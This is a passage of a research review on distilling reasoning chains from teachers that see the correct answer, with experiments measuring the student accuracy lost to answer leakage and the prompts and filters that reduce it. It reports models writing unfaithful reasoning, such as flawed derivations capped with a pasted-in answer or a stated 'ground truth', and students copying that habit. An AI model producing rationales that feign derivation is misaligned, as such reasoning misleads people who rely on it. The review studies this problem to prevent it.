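| Announces the answer | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Sound rationales that pass the filter make up 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of all samples, guesses that pass make up 0.699 × 0.25 = 17.5%, and announcements that pass make up 0.1%. Dividing each percentage by their total, 46.1%, gives the shares after filtering.

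A teacher that sees the answer might write announcements half the time instead of once in a thousand. The filter would pass them all, so they would make up at least half of the dataset.

The posterior can also contain a lot of bad reasoning, since more than a third of the filtered rationales in the four-option case are lucky guesses. Phan and colleagues found that correct answers with wrong reasoning were much less common on GSM8K, which has numerical answers, than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks are multiple-choice. In one multiple-choice problem, loquats are the cheapest fruit and plums cost less than apples. The model correctly chose plums as the second most expensive, even though it had written that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which would make apples second.

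The model answered one GSM8K problem correctly only by coincidence. It counted five letters instead of four in the surname of "Jamie Grey" and later forgot to add two letters back, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

### TRICE

Phan and colleagues built a training method, TRICE, that samples towards the posterior without discarding hard questions. It works as follows.

1. A program stores one rationale for each training question.
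2. In each round, the model writes a new rationale for some of the questions, without seeing their answers.
3. If the new rationale reaches the gold answer, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, the old one stays.
4. The model trains on the stored rationales that are correct.

Over successive rounds, the stored rationales come closer to being samples from the posterior. A question the model solves one time in fifty gets a new rationale about every fifty rounds, and the model can train on the old one in the meantime. The full version also makes failed rationales less likely, which reduces random variation in the training signal.

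Even leaving its hints aside, STaR tends to neglect questions that the model rarely solves. Zelikman and colleagues describe its filter as an approximation to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Phan and colleagues show that this method optimizes the probability of a correct answer rather than its logarithm, which multiplies each question's weight by the model's current chance of solving it. A question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a fiftieth of the weight of one that it solves half the time.

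The methods were tested on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. Training adjusted a set of numerical inputs placed before each question and left the model's own parameters unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Answer-blind sampling with a filter | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE eventually found a correct rationale for almost 99% of the training questions in both datasets, while STaR found one for 91.6% and 80.2%. Simple filtering did better than TRICE on GSM8K, contrary to the paper's discussion. Both methods target the same posterior, so the theory doesn't predict which will do better.

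TRICE needs an initial rationale for each question. On BIG-Bench Hard, Phan and colleagues generated these with a prompt that stated the answer and then asked the model to think step by step. On GSM8K, this made training slower and the results worse, so they used initial rationales written without seeing the answer. They give no figures, but the result is surprising because TRICE replaces an initial rationale as soon as the model solves the question unaided. They suggest that seeing the answer sometimes leads the model to write untrustworthy explanations.

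They had also tried to train a model, called a guide, to write rationales for a correct answer it was shown. Its reasoning closely followed that of the answer-blind model until the end, where it pasted in the correct answer. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The guide took the new value to be $120,000, calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the correct answer, a profit of $70,000.

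Phan and colleagues found that, on average, the guide's reasoning was about 1.8 times as likely under the guide as under the answer-blind model (a divergence of 0.61 nats), while its final answer was about three billion billion times as likely (42.5 nats). So the guide made the same mistakes as before and then ignored them, rather than reasoning backwards from the answer. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary experiments with STaR's hints, where models often wrote wrong reasoning and then gave the correct answer.

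### When answer-blind sampling finds nothing

The filter keeps nothing if no sample is correct. If a model solves a question once in ten thousand tries, the posterior still exists, but sampling from it by filtering is too expensive for most developers.

A model shown the answer may then produce good reasoning that it would otherwise miss. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions that it had failed in all eight attempts. GPT-5 judged that more than half of the new rationales were coherent and showed no sign that the model had seen the answer. One question asked which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, meaning the share of its maximum output that it delivers. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power, assuming that water always flows. With the answer, geothermal, it noted that hydroelectric output varies with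 place and season while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

These questions may have been easier for the model than they seem. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. GPT-5 also judged only whether the reasoning was coherent, not whether a solver could have found it without the answer.

*ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, where training on a question stalls if every attempt fails. It argues that a useful rationale must be likely under the current model and must raise the chance of the correct answer, which are the two factors of the posterior. Compared with expert-written solutions, rationales that the model wrote with the answer in view were more probable under the model and led to better results on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems.

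Lin and colleagues also offer a proof. Let *s* be the chance that a rationale leads to the gold answer, and μ its average over answer-blind rationales. Its average over the posterior is

$$\mu + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

which is never lower than μ. In the four-option example above, it is 68%, up from 46%. The proof is correct, but it describes the posterior, and Lin and colleagues apply it to a model that has the answer in its prompt. It supports filtered answer-blind samples at least as well. Announcements also have the highest possible *s*, so a high average doesn't show that the reasoning is good.

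### Correcting for the answer

A developer can sample from a model that sees the answer and still train towards the posterior, by giving each rationale a weight:

$$w(r) = \frac{p(r \mid q)}{T(r \mid q, a^*)} \times p(a^* \mid q, r)$$

Suppose the teacher in the four-option example writes announcements 50% of the time and sound rationales 40% of the time. An announcement gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and a sound rationale gets 0.3 / 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.71, more than 350 times as much. *LeAct* (2026), which uses such weights to learn from experts' recorded actions, distinguishes between the two factors. The ratio measures whether the writer exploited the answer, but not whether the rationale helps decide the answer.

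An ordinary distillation pipeline applies the correctness filter but has no equivalent of the ratio. Lee and colleagues found that students trained this way lost accuracy in mathematics and code.

The ratio is a product over every token in the chain, so for chains of thousands of tokens it varies enormously from one chain to the next and is hard to use. It also tends to fall as a chain gets longer. When Phan and colleagues trained their guide with such weights, it sometimes learned to write empty rationales.

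Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use the geometric mean of the per-token ratios in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. This is more stable but makes the correction much weaker. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, the announcement's ratio of 0.002 becomes 0.994 and the sound rationale's 0.75 becomes 0.9997. In their main experiments, they kept only the highest-weighted of eight chains, so even a small difference could decide which one the student trained on.

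They also trained the model that sees the answer to imitate successful chains written without it, because the model might otherwise learn to leak the answer into its reasoning. The resulting student, built on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for ordinary distillation on the same questions. Part of that gain may come from having two chains per question instead of one. When they removed the answer from the sampling model's prompt, the average fell to 48.2%. This is good evidence that a visible answer can help when the pipeline partly corrects for it, although, oddly, the version without the answer did worse than ordinary distillation.

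*RAVR* instead trains a single model on both kinds of prompt. It rewards a rationale written with the answer only if that rationale makes the gold answer more likely than the rationales the model writes without it. A penalty on the difference between the model's distributions of rationales under the two prompts pulls them together. After training on general questions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 44.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for the best method without answer-conditioning. After training on mathematics, the averages were 45.0% and 44.3%. Removing the penalty improved results slightly on the mathematics data, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the answers added little there beyond flagging errors.

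The advantage disappeared in a later comparison. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions using several methods with the same settings. The model averaged 37.8% on nine benchmarks before training, 47.8% with RAVR and 47.9% with the best answer-blind method. It reached 50.2% with their own method, CoVRL, which randomly chooses whether to show the model the answer to each training question. Equal odds worked best. Showing the answer 90% of the time did worse, which they attribute to the mismatch with ordinary use, when the model doesn't see the answer, but showing it only 10% of the time did worse still.

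CoVRL's weights correct each token towards an equal mixture of the distributions with and without the answer, rather than directly towards the posterior. If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the answer and 0.01 without it, its probability under the mixture is 0.255, so the weight only cuts its influence by about half. A separate penalty has to pull the mixture towards what the model would write without the answer.

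Such penalties may not be enough to prevent leakage. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) argues that methods like RAVR are highly prone to it, because the model uses the answer as a shortcut and is then trained to imitate the resulting reasoning without seeing the answer. The paper proposes two penalties. One draws the answer-blind distribution towards the answer-conditioned one, and the other keeps the answer-conditioned distribution close to what is possible without the answer.

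In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first attempts every question unaided. If all of its attempts at a question fail, it is shown only the opening part of a reference solution in the next round. Training keeps the guided attempts that earn a higher reward than the unaided ones. The method requires a worked solution for each question, which many datasets don't have.

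## What answer-conditioned chains do to the student's accuracy

An ordinary distillation pipeline makes none of these corrections. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues measured the loss in the student's accuracy by comparing two training sets that differed only in whether the teacher's prompt contained the answer.

### Two sets of correct chains

The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were copies of the same model.

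1. Qwen3-8B wrote two chains for each mathematics problem with the usual instruction to solve it. It wrote two more with a prompt that added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it.
2. A program checked the final answers and kept the first correct chain of each kind.
3. Lee and colleagues kept the 935 problems that had a correct chain of both kinds.
4. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind chains (the blind student) and another on the answer-conditioned chains (the conditioned student), with identical settings. In both training sets, the student's prompt contained only the question.

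Magister and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the quality of PaLM's chains from the effect of their number. Here both sets of chains cover the same problems and every chain ends in the correct answer, so any difference between the students must come from how the teacher wrote the chains. The leakage penalty is the blind student's accuracy minus the conditioned student's. The table gives averages over three training runs, in per cent.

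| Test problems | Blind student | Conditioned student | Leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competitions) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, two hardest of five levels | 92.6 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| Minerva (university science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (hard competitions) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. The blind student scored between 94.6% and 95.4% across runs, so its accuracy did not measurably change, which is unsurprising for a model trained on its own ordinary output. The conditioned student scored much lower than the original model, between 78.0% and 79.6% across runs.

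The loss in accuracy mostly grows with difficulty. On MATH-500, it works out to about 12 points on the three easier levels and 20 on the two hardest. On Minerva, the conditioned student solved about a fifth fewer problems than the blind student, a relative loss similar to that on the hardest MATH-500 levels. The loss in points looks smaller because the blind student solved fewer than half of Minerva's problems. AIME has only 60 problems, and each student's score moved by 10 points between runs, but the gap between the students stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 points.

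The damage also took only about twenty parameter updates, because Lee and colleagues went through the set once, in batches of 48 chains. So little training more likely changed how the model approaches problems than erased much of its mathematical knowledge.

The conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, and students might simply learn less from shorter chains. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind chain to the length of the conditioned chain for the same problem and trained another student. That student scored 95.0%, although most of its training chains must have stopped before the argument ended.

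### Announcing the answer

The answer-first rate is the share of chains that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 46.8% for the conditioned chains and about 26% for the blind ones. Most of the early answers in the conditioned chains come at the very start, since 41.9% of these chains state the answer within the first 5% of the reasoning, compared with 13.3% of blind chains. The typical conditioned chain first states its answer less than a third of the way through, and the typical blind chain a little over halfway through.

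Many of the conditioned chains state the answer before they contain enough work to derive it. An early answer can be legitimate, since a solver may find the answer to an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the chain checking it.

The conditioned student learned to state its answer early, even though its own prompts contained no answer. On MATH-500, it stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its chains, compared with 36.5% for the blind student and 38.7% for the model before training. Some of this difference could come from the mix of problems each student answered, so Lee and colleagues also compared the students on the 390 problems that both solved. On those problems, the rate was 45.4% for the conditioned student and 35.6% for the blind student.

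The conditioned student had stated its final answer early in 74.2% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 44.7% of the cases where it was right. This is consistent with the student guessing an answer before deriving it and then producing reasoning that supports it, but hard problems could cause both the guessing and the errors. Early guessing would also explain why the loss of accuracy grows with difficulty, since a first guess is more often right on a grade-school problem than on an AIME problem.

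The evidence from the students' outputs is weaker than that from the training chains. The conditioned student writes longer chains, so the first 20% of each covers more text. When Lee and colleagues instead counted answers within a fixed number of characters, the difference on problems both students solved shrank from 9.8 points to between 2.3 and 4.4.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

The conditioned student lost accuracy because it gave more wrong answers and more often ran out of tokens before answering. The loss was largest with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, where slowness matters most, but it was still about 16 points at the full limit of 32,768. If the student were only slower, the larger limit would have closed the gap.

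On problems that both students finished, the conditioned student's accuracy was between 7.3 and 9.5 points lower, which is roughly half of the total gap. In the first run, the blind student solved 86 problems that the conditioned student missed, while the reverse was true of only 8. Of those 86, the conditioned student gave a wrong answer to 51 and never finished the other 35.

The conditioned student's chains on MATH-500 were 29% longer than the blind student's, at about 17,900 characters compared with 13,900, even though the typical conditioned training chain was about a quarter shorter than the typical blind one. One possible explanation is that the teacher could stop as soon as its working agreed with the answer in its prompt. The student can only compare its working with its own guess, and it may keep trying to reconcile them when they disagree.

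### Splitting the chains and deleting one line

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the early answers cause the harm. They split the 935 conditioned chains into 438 that state the answer in the first 20% of the reasoning and 497 that state it later or not at all, and trained a separate student on each group.

The two groups cover different problems, and the early group contains more easy ones, so two more students were trained on the blind chains for the same problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in the first of three runs.

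| Problems | Trained on blind chains | Trained on conditioned chains | Leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the conditioned chain | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| 497 with a late answer in the conditioned chain | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The students trained on blind chains scored almost the same, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the gap between the students trained on early-answer and late-answer chains. In the other two runs, the early-answer student scored 71.8% and 66.0%, and the late-answer student scored 85.0% and 84.0%. Chain length doesn't explain the gap either, because the early-answer chains are longer. The early-answer student also failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer to 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the late-answer student.

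However, nearly half of the blind chains for the first group of problems (48.9%) also state the answer early, and they did no visible harm. The harm seems to depend on whether a chain has worked out the answer by the time it states it, which the answer-first rate can't measure. The rate is a useful warning sign in a large set of chains, but stating the answer early is a poor test of any single chain.

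Training on chains that state the answer late still lowers the student's accuracy by 8.6 points, so stating the answer early isn't the only cause of the drop. The answer in the prompt can steer a teacher without appearing in the chain, for instance by leading it straight to the method that works.

Lee and colleagues deleted only the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 early-answer chains. This line was typically about 300 characters long, or 1.4% of the chain. A student trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, up from 64.2%. That closes 83% of the gap to the blind student and is slightly better than the result for chains that state the answer late.

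Most of the text in these chains was therefore usable. If the teacher had built its whole argument backwards from the answer, removing one line shouldn't have helped so much. But 300 characters is about fifty words, so the line may contain both the answer and a statement that the answer is already known and the task is to justify it. The edit removes both, so we can't tell which of them the student learned from. Lee and colleagues also give only one score for this student.

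Singh, Pathak and Singh (October 2026) found a related effect in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*. They showed an 8-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 patient histories with their diagnoses and told it to keep the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning, but it often wrote that "the ground truth is" a certain disease. A 1.5-billion-parameter student copied the phrase and used it in 33.9% of its responses about new patients, whose diagnoses it had not been shown. When the student used the phrase, it named the wrong disease 89.1% of the time.

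When Singh and colleagues deleted the phrase from the training chains, the student's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%, a far smaller gain than in mathematics. The original student got only 2.7% of cases right when it wrote the phrase with a wrong disease, and 20.5% when it didn't write the phrase at all. This gap overstates the phrase's harm because the first group of cases was also harder. The student trained without the phrase scored only 10.6% on them. The study trained each student once and trained none on answer-blind chains, so it shows how the phrase affects accuracy but not how showing the teacher the diagnosis does.

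### Other teachers and smaller students

One possible objection is that the main experiment favours the blind chains. They are samples of the student's ordinary output, so training on them changes little, while any unfamiliar text might lower the accuracy of a model that already scores 95%. Training Qwen3-8B on the gold data from the wider collection, which includes subjects other than mathematics, did lower its MATH-500 score to 90.8%.

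Experiments with chains from other model families address much of this objection, because even their blind chains are unfamiliar to Qwen3-8B. With chains from Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, the student scored 94.0% after blind training and 79.2% after conditioned training, a drop of 14.8 points. With chains from GLM-Z1-9B, it scored 93.0% and 82.8%, a drop of 10.2 points. Unfamiliar chains alone lowered accuracy by only one or two points. In the GLM experiment, a student trained on blind chains cut to the length of the conditioned ones scored 90.9%, so length may account for about two of the 10.2 points.

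The evidence is much weaker for a large teacher and a small student. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the two sets of chains from Qwen3-8B. The average penalty was 6.9 points, but the three runs gave 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, which is too much variation to rule out a true penalty of zero.

Both small students also scored lower after training than before. Qwen3-1.7B scored 92.6% before training, 85.7% after training on the blind chains and 78.9% after training on the conditioned ones. Training on a larger model's blind chains thus accounted for about half of the total drop. Kajitsuka and colleagues had seen similar losses in Qwen2.5 models. In eight models that trained on their own chains, the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The largest penalty came from a single run of Qwen3-1.7B.

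One of the eight helps reconcile these results with the older ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6% on MATH-500 before training, which left it more room to improve. Blind chains raised its score to 89.7%, and conditioned chains to 82.4%. Conditioned chains therefore helped this model, but less than a third as much as blind chains did on the same problems. The gains that Zelikman and colleagues and Magister and colleagues reported could likewise be real but smaller than blind chains would have produced.

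### Code

In programming, the "answer" is a working solution, and a program is correct if it passes a set of tests. Qwen3-8B wrote chains for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, both with and without the reference solution in its prompt. Lee and colleagues kept the 379 exercises for which both resulting programs passed every test.

On MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP, the blind student passed 68.3% of the problems and the conditioned student passed 58.8%. The 9.5-point penalty is the average of 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points. The penalty on HumanEval+ was 9.2 points, but that is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself. Cutting the blind chains to the length of the conditioned ones made almost no difference on MBPP+.

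The teacher again used the reference solution early. Within the first 20% of the reasoning, 13.0% of the conditioned chains repeated a piece of it word for word, compared with 1.3% of the blind chains. By the end, 92.1% had done so, compared with 12.2% of the blind chains. A chain that copies the reference will pass the tests, so the filter keeps it.

### Multiple-choice questions

Lee and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, the blind student scored 54.8% and the conditioned student 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the blind student scored 37.6% and the conditioned student 40.2%. Both differences could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that conditioning does harm only on tasks that need a multi-step derivation.

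This result calls for caution because the students were the same ones as before, trained on mathematics problems. It shows that a habit learned from mathematics did not spread to multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show what happens when students train on a teacher's explanations of known answers to multiple-choice questions, which is how most of the early work used the technique.

The other reason is that the scores are strangely low. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-8B 62.0% on GPQA-Diamond when it writes out its reasoning first and 39.3% when it doesn't. Lee and colleagues measured 41.9% for the same model before training, close to the score without reasoning. Their MMLU score of 54.9% is also far below the 79.5% and 87.5% that the report gives for a corrected version of that benchmark. If something in the test kept the model from reasoning at length or caused its answers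 to be misread, the scores would not have shown damage to its reasoning.

An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues also suggests that training on answer-conditioned chains can lower GPQA-Diamond scores. They gave a 235-billion-parameter model 100,000 chat requests, each with a finished response, had it write the reasoning, and trained Qwen3-8B on the results. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 58.1% to 49.5% on GPQA-Diamond and from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. The larger Qwen3-32B fell less, from 64.1% to 60.6% on GPQA-Diamond and from 73.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2025.

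That test can't show how much of these drops came from leakage, because no student in it trained on answer-blind reasoning for the same requests. Chat requests contain little competition mathematics, so training on them might have hurt AIME scores however the teacher wrote the reasoning. But the way the teacher wrote it did affect the scores. When the teacher saw the same responses but worked from an abstract outline of the steps, Qwen3-8B scored 44.2% on AIME, recovering about 11 of the 37 points it had lost.

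Showing the answer may still matter less when a question needs little derivation, since the explanations with and without the label were so similar in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*. Peng and colleagues also made a small comparison on ArenaHard, where a judge model rates responses to open-ended requests. Answer-blind reasoning scored 45.2 against 44.0 for answer-conditioned reasoning with one teacher, and 37.8 against 35.4 with another. These gaps favor answer-blind reasoning, as in mathematics, but are much smaller.

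### How far the result reaches

Lee and colleagues' experiment is well controlled but small. The main training sets have 935 chains, and developers often use many times that number. A larger set might weaken the habit or strengthen it. The only test of this was on Qwen3-1.7B, where a set four times the original size, with 807 pairs of chains, reduced the penalty from 29.8 to 24.8 points. None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters, and several of the results for other models and settings come from a single run. Lee and colleagues treat these single-run results as evidence that the penalty exists, not as measurements of its exact size.

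The comparison excludes Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which scored below 5% on MATH-500 after training on either kind of chain. Its two students gave a final answer to only 3 and 31 of the 500 problems and filled most of their responses with repetition. Excluding the model was reasonable, since comparing two students that rarely reach an answer reveals little. But the model failed under these training settings even with blind chains, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 12 points after blind training, so fine-tuning a reasoning model this way can lower its accuracy even when the teacher isn't shown the answer.

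The main experiment uses 935 problems, all of which Qwen3-8B had solved without help. It therefore leaves out the problems for which developers most want to show the answer. Lee and colleagues tested those separately and found a smaller drop in accuracy. In the main experiment, the prompt gives the teacher the answer and also asks it to reach that answer. A further test indicated that the request caused most of the drop.

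No direct replication or rebuttal seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest independent result, from the same month as the original, comes from Ma and colleagues, who used teachers to score the student's own reasoning. A teacher with the gold answer in its prompt improved the student by 0.3 points in mathematics, compared with 8.1 points for a teacher without it.

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (October 2026) showed that a model with access to the solution can also help if another model writes the chain. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking attempt olympiad and AIME problems without the solution. A second model, the tutor, compared the attempt with a reference solution. When the attempt stalled, the tutor cut it back to the last useful step and inserted a hint, which at first only named the next goal. If the attempt stalled again, the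 next hint revealed more, up to carrying out the single step blocking progress.

A student with 4 billion parameters scored 64.4% on recent AIME problems after training on these repaired chains. It scored 60.6% after training on unedited chains from the same model, and 59.9% when a filter had removed the incorrect ones. The gain is modest, and the repaired set also contains more solved problems than the filtered one. Still, the student learned from chains that depended on privileged information. Those chains introduce the information one step at a time, after the model has tried to continue without it, and do not give the final answer at the top.

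## Prompts and filters that reduce the damage

Lee and colleagues advise developers not to show the teacher the answer. Developers who have a reason to show it can still avoid much of the harm, and the easiest way is to change a sentence in the prompt.

### Changing the request

Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction, to separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of being asked to reach it. The table shows the leakage penalty on MATH-500 in percentage points.

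| Instruction to the teacher | Leakage penalty |
|---|---|
| Write the reasoning that reaches this answer | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 4.3 |
| Treat the answer as a final check | 1.3 |
| Solve the problem, with the answer supplied "out of band", apart from the task | 0.7 |

The teacher could read the answer in all four cases, but the last two students lost less than a tenth as much accuracy as the first. Most of the harm therefore comes from asking the teacher to work towards the answer, rather than from showing it the answer. A teacher can satisfy that request with text that starts from the answer. If it is asked to solve the problem instead, it can still reason as it normally would.

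The last two penalties may be about a point too low. Lee and colleagues trained those students with a memory-saving technique, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2%, about a point above the usual answer-blind student, the baseline for both penalties.

A more serious limit is that Qwen3-8B could already solve these problems, so it could ignore the answer it was shown. On a problem it can't solve, a neutral instruction may only produce another failed attempt.

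Telling a teacher to hide the answer does not remove its reason to use the answer. Peng and colleagues found that instructing the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end increased the answer's influence on each next token. They measured this influence on a scale from reasoning written without the answer (low) to the response itself copied in as the reasoning (high). The score rose from 47.5 to 52.5 with that instruction, and to 52.7 with a sterner version that threatened the model.

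With the sterner instruction, the score of the student, Qwen3-8B, rose from 50.8 to 52.8 on ArenaHard but fell from 38.2 to 33.0 on MultiChallenge, which tests multi-turn conversations. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

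Their alternative has the teacher write an outline first, then write the full reasoning from it. Each step in the outline has a label, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description without any values ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The teacher can see the answer throughout, but the score for the answer's influence falls to 33.3.

Peng and colleagues compared this method with answer-blind generation on 16,000 requests. On ArenaHard, the outline method scored 48.2, and answer-blind generation scored 46.7 when the teacher chose the best of three attempts. With a different teacher, the scores were nearly equal, at 39.6 and 39.2. Fine-tuning the teacher to write such outlines raised the outline method's scores to 55.1 and 44.0. Part of the outline method's lead may come from the responses rather than the reasoning, because the supplied responses had been repeatedly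 improved, while an answer-blind teacher has to write its own.

Prescribing the order of the reasoning can also help. Kang and colleagues' teacher explained Chinese criminal judgments by starting from the outcome. They switched to a prompt that requires the four steps of the rationale in order, from the facts to the sentence. The new prompt still includes the judgment and asks how to deduce it. To measure the effect, they trained another student on rationales generated with the old answer-first prompt and kept everything else the same.

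| Teacher's prompt | Sentence score after fine-tuning | Sentence score after reinforcement learning | Responds correctly to an edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.404 | 0.522 | 60% |
| Four steps in order | 0.422 | 0.551 | 83% |

The sentence score is 1 for an exact prediction and falls as the relative error grows. A prediction of 10 months when the court gave 12 scores 0.61. If every case had the same relative error, the rise from 0.522 to 0.551 would mean the error fell from about 22% to 20%, so the improvement is small.

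The last column shows a much larger difference. Legal experts took 500 test cases and edited one decisive fact in each, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug, so that the outcome should change. They checked whether the statute, charge or sentence in the student's output changed in the expected direction. A student trained on the ordered rationales reached 61% after fine-tuning alone, while the student trained on answer-first rationales reached 60% only after the whole reinforcement learning stage.

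Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that one way of explaining a known outcome is better than another. It doesn't show how much either one reduces accuracy, because they did not train a student on rationales from a teacher that hadn't seen the judgment.

### Showing the answer only after a failure

Rescue limits the number of chains that the teacher writes with the answer in view. Lee and colleagues tested it by comparing students trained only on the teacher's correct answer-blind chains with students trained on those chains plus rescued chains for problems the teacher had failed. Each model was its own teacher. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

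| Model | Share of rescued chains in the mixed set | Before training | Answer-blind chains only | With rescued chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 90.7 |

The rescued chains all ended in the correct answer and covered problems that were not in the other student's training data. Adding them still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 points for the DeepSeek model. The 1.5-point drop is weaker evidence of harm because it averages only two runs, although accuracy fell in both.

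These losses are smaller than expected from the share of rescued chains. In the main experiment, training entirely on answer-conditioned chains lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.2 points, so a proportional loss would be 45.8% of that, or 7.4 points. The same calculation for the DeepSeek model gives 2.0 points. Lee and colleagues think the students learned something useful from the new problems, which made up for part of the harm.

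The DeepSeek result also shows that a developer could easily miss the problem. The student trained with rescued chains scored 11 points higher than before training, which looks like a success. The developer would learn that the pipeline does slightly better without those chains only by training a second student that never sees them.

A developer could combine rescue with one of the neutral instructions, which did little harm in the first comparison. But a teacher that has already failed a problem will probably fail it again more often without an instruction to reach the answer.

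### Screening a teacher before training

Some models are much more likely than others to start a chain by stating an answer they have been shown. Lee and colleagues measure this tendency to estimate the damage before any training. The developer has a candidate teacher write a small sample of chains with the answer in the prompt and another without it, then subtracts the share of chains that start with the answer in one sample from the share in the other.

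Lee and colleagues compared this rise with the leakage penalty in eight models, each trained on its own chains. The correlation was 0.96, and their figures imply about one point of penalty for each point of rise. For Nvidia's Nemotron model, the answer-first rate was 22.1% without the answer and 40.0% with it. A line fitted to six other models predicted a penalty of 17.4 points from that 17.9-point rise, and the actual penalty was 17.6. The prediction for Qwen3-1.7B was less accurate, at 24.4 points against an actual penalty of 29.8. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the rate didn't rise, and the penalty was only 1.2 points.

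The correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Models that were more accurate before training also tended to lose more, which could explain part of the correlation, but it was still 0.91 after Lee and colleagues adjusted for initial accuracy.

The measure is less reliable when the student is much smaller than the teacher. Qwen3-8B's rate rose by 20.8 points, which would suggest a loss of about 21 points, but its chains lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by only 6.9 points on average, with wide variation between runs. The measure predicted the loss more closely when Qwen3-8B was the student and the teachers came from other families. The student's score fell by 14.8 points with Nemotron's chains and by 10.2 with those of GLM-Z1-9B, whose rate rose by 11.1 points. Developers can therefore use the measure to choose between teachers, but it isn't reliable enough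 to forecast a particular student's loss.

It also requires an answer that a program can find in the text, such as a number. For multiple-choice questions, a developer could instead use Ma and colleagues' wrong-answer test, although their experiment doesn't show whether teachers that follow more wrong answers also produce worse students.

### Repairing a failed attempt

The next group of methods starts from an attempt that the teacher, or the model in training, made without help. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) applies this idea to agents that fix software. After a failed attempt, an expert model reads a compressed record of it alongside the correct solution and writes a hint, usually one sentence, about what went wrong. The agent then tries again with the hint but without the full solution, so it has less to copy.

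*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows the teacher the answer but has it keep the opening of its own attempt. The researchers wanted reasoning chains for problems that more sampling wouldn't solve. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, still had no correct solution to about 13% of the hard problems in AIME 2025 after 64 attempts. For training, they used 919 older AIME problems.

1. The teacher attempts each problem 30 times without the answer, and a program keeps correct chains.
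2. If fewer than 15 attempts succeed, the teacher makes 30 more with the answer in its prompt.
3. If at most one of the first 30 attempts succeeded, a program takes ten failed attempts and finds a point in each where the teacher became uncertain. The teacher sees the answer and the text up to that point, and writes 20 continuations.
4. A filter removes the most suspicious fifth of the chains from steps 2 and 3.
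5. The student trains first on the answer-blind chains, then on a mixture that includes the hinted ones, and finally on all three kinds.

The program finds that point by averaging the entropy of the teacher's next-token predictions over each paragraph of the attempt and looking for the largest increase from one paragraph to the next. If the first five averages are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 1.3 and 0.9, the largest increase is at the fourth paragraph, so the program keeps the first three. It searches only the first third of the attempt because Zhang and colleagues expect an early mistake in the plan to ruin everything after it.

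The filter in step 4 looks for sudden leaps to the answer. For each paragraph *s*, it calculates

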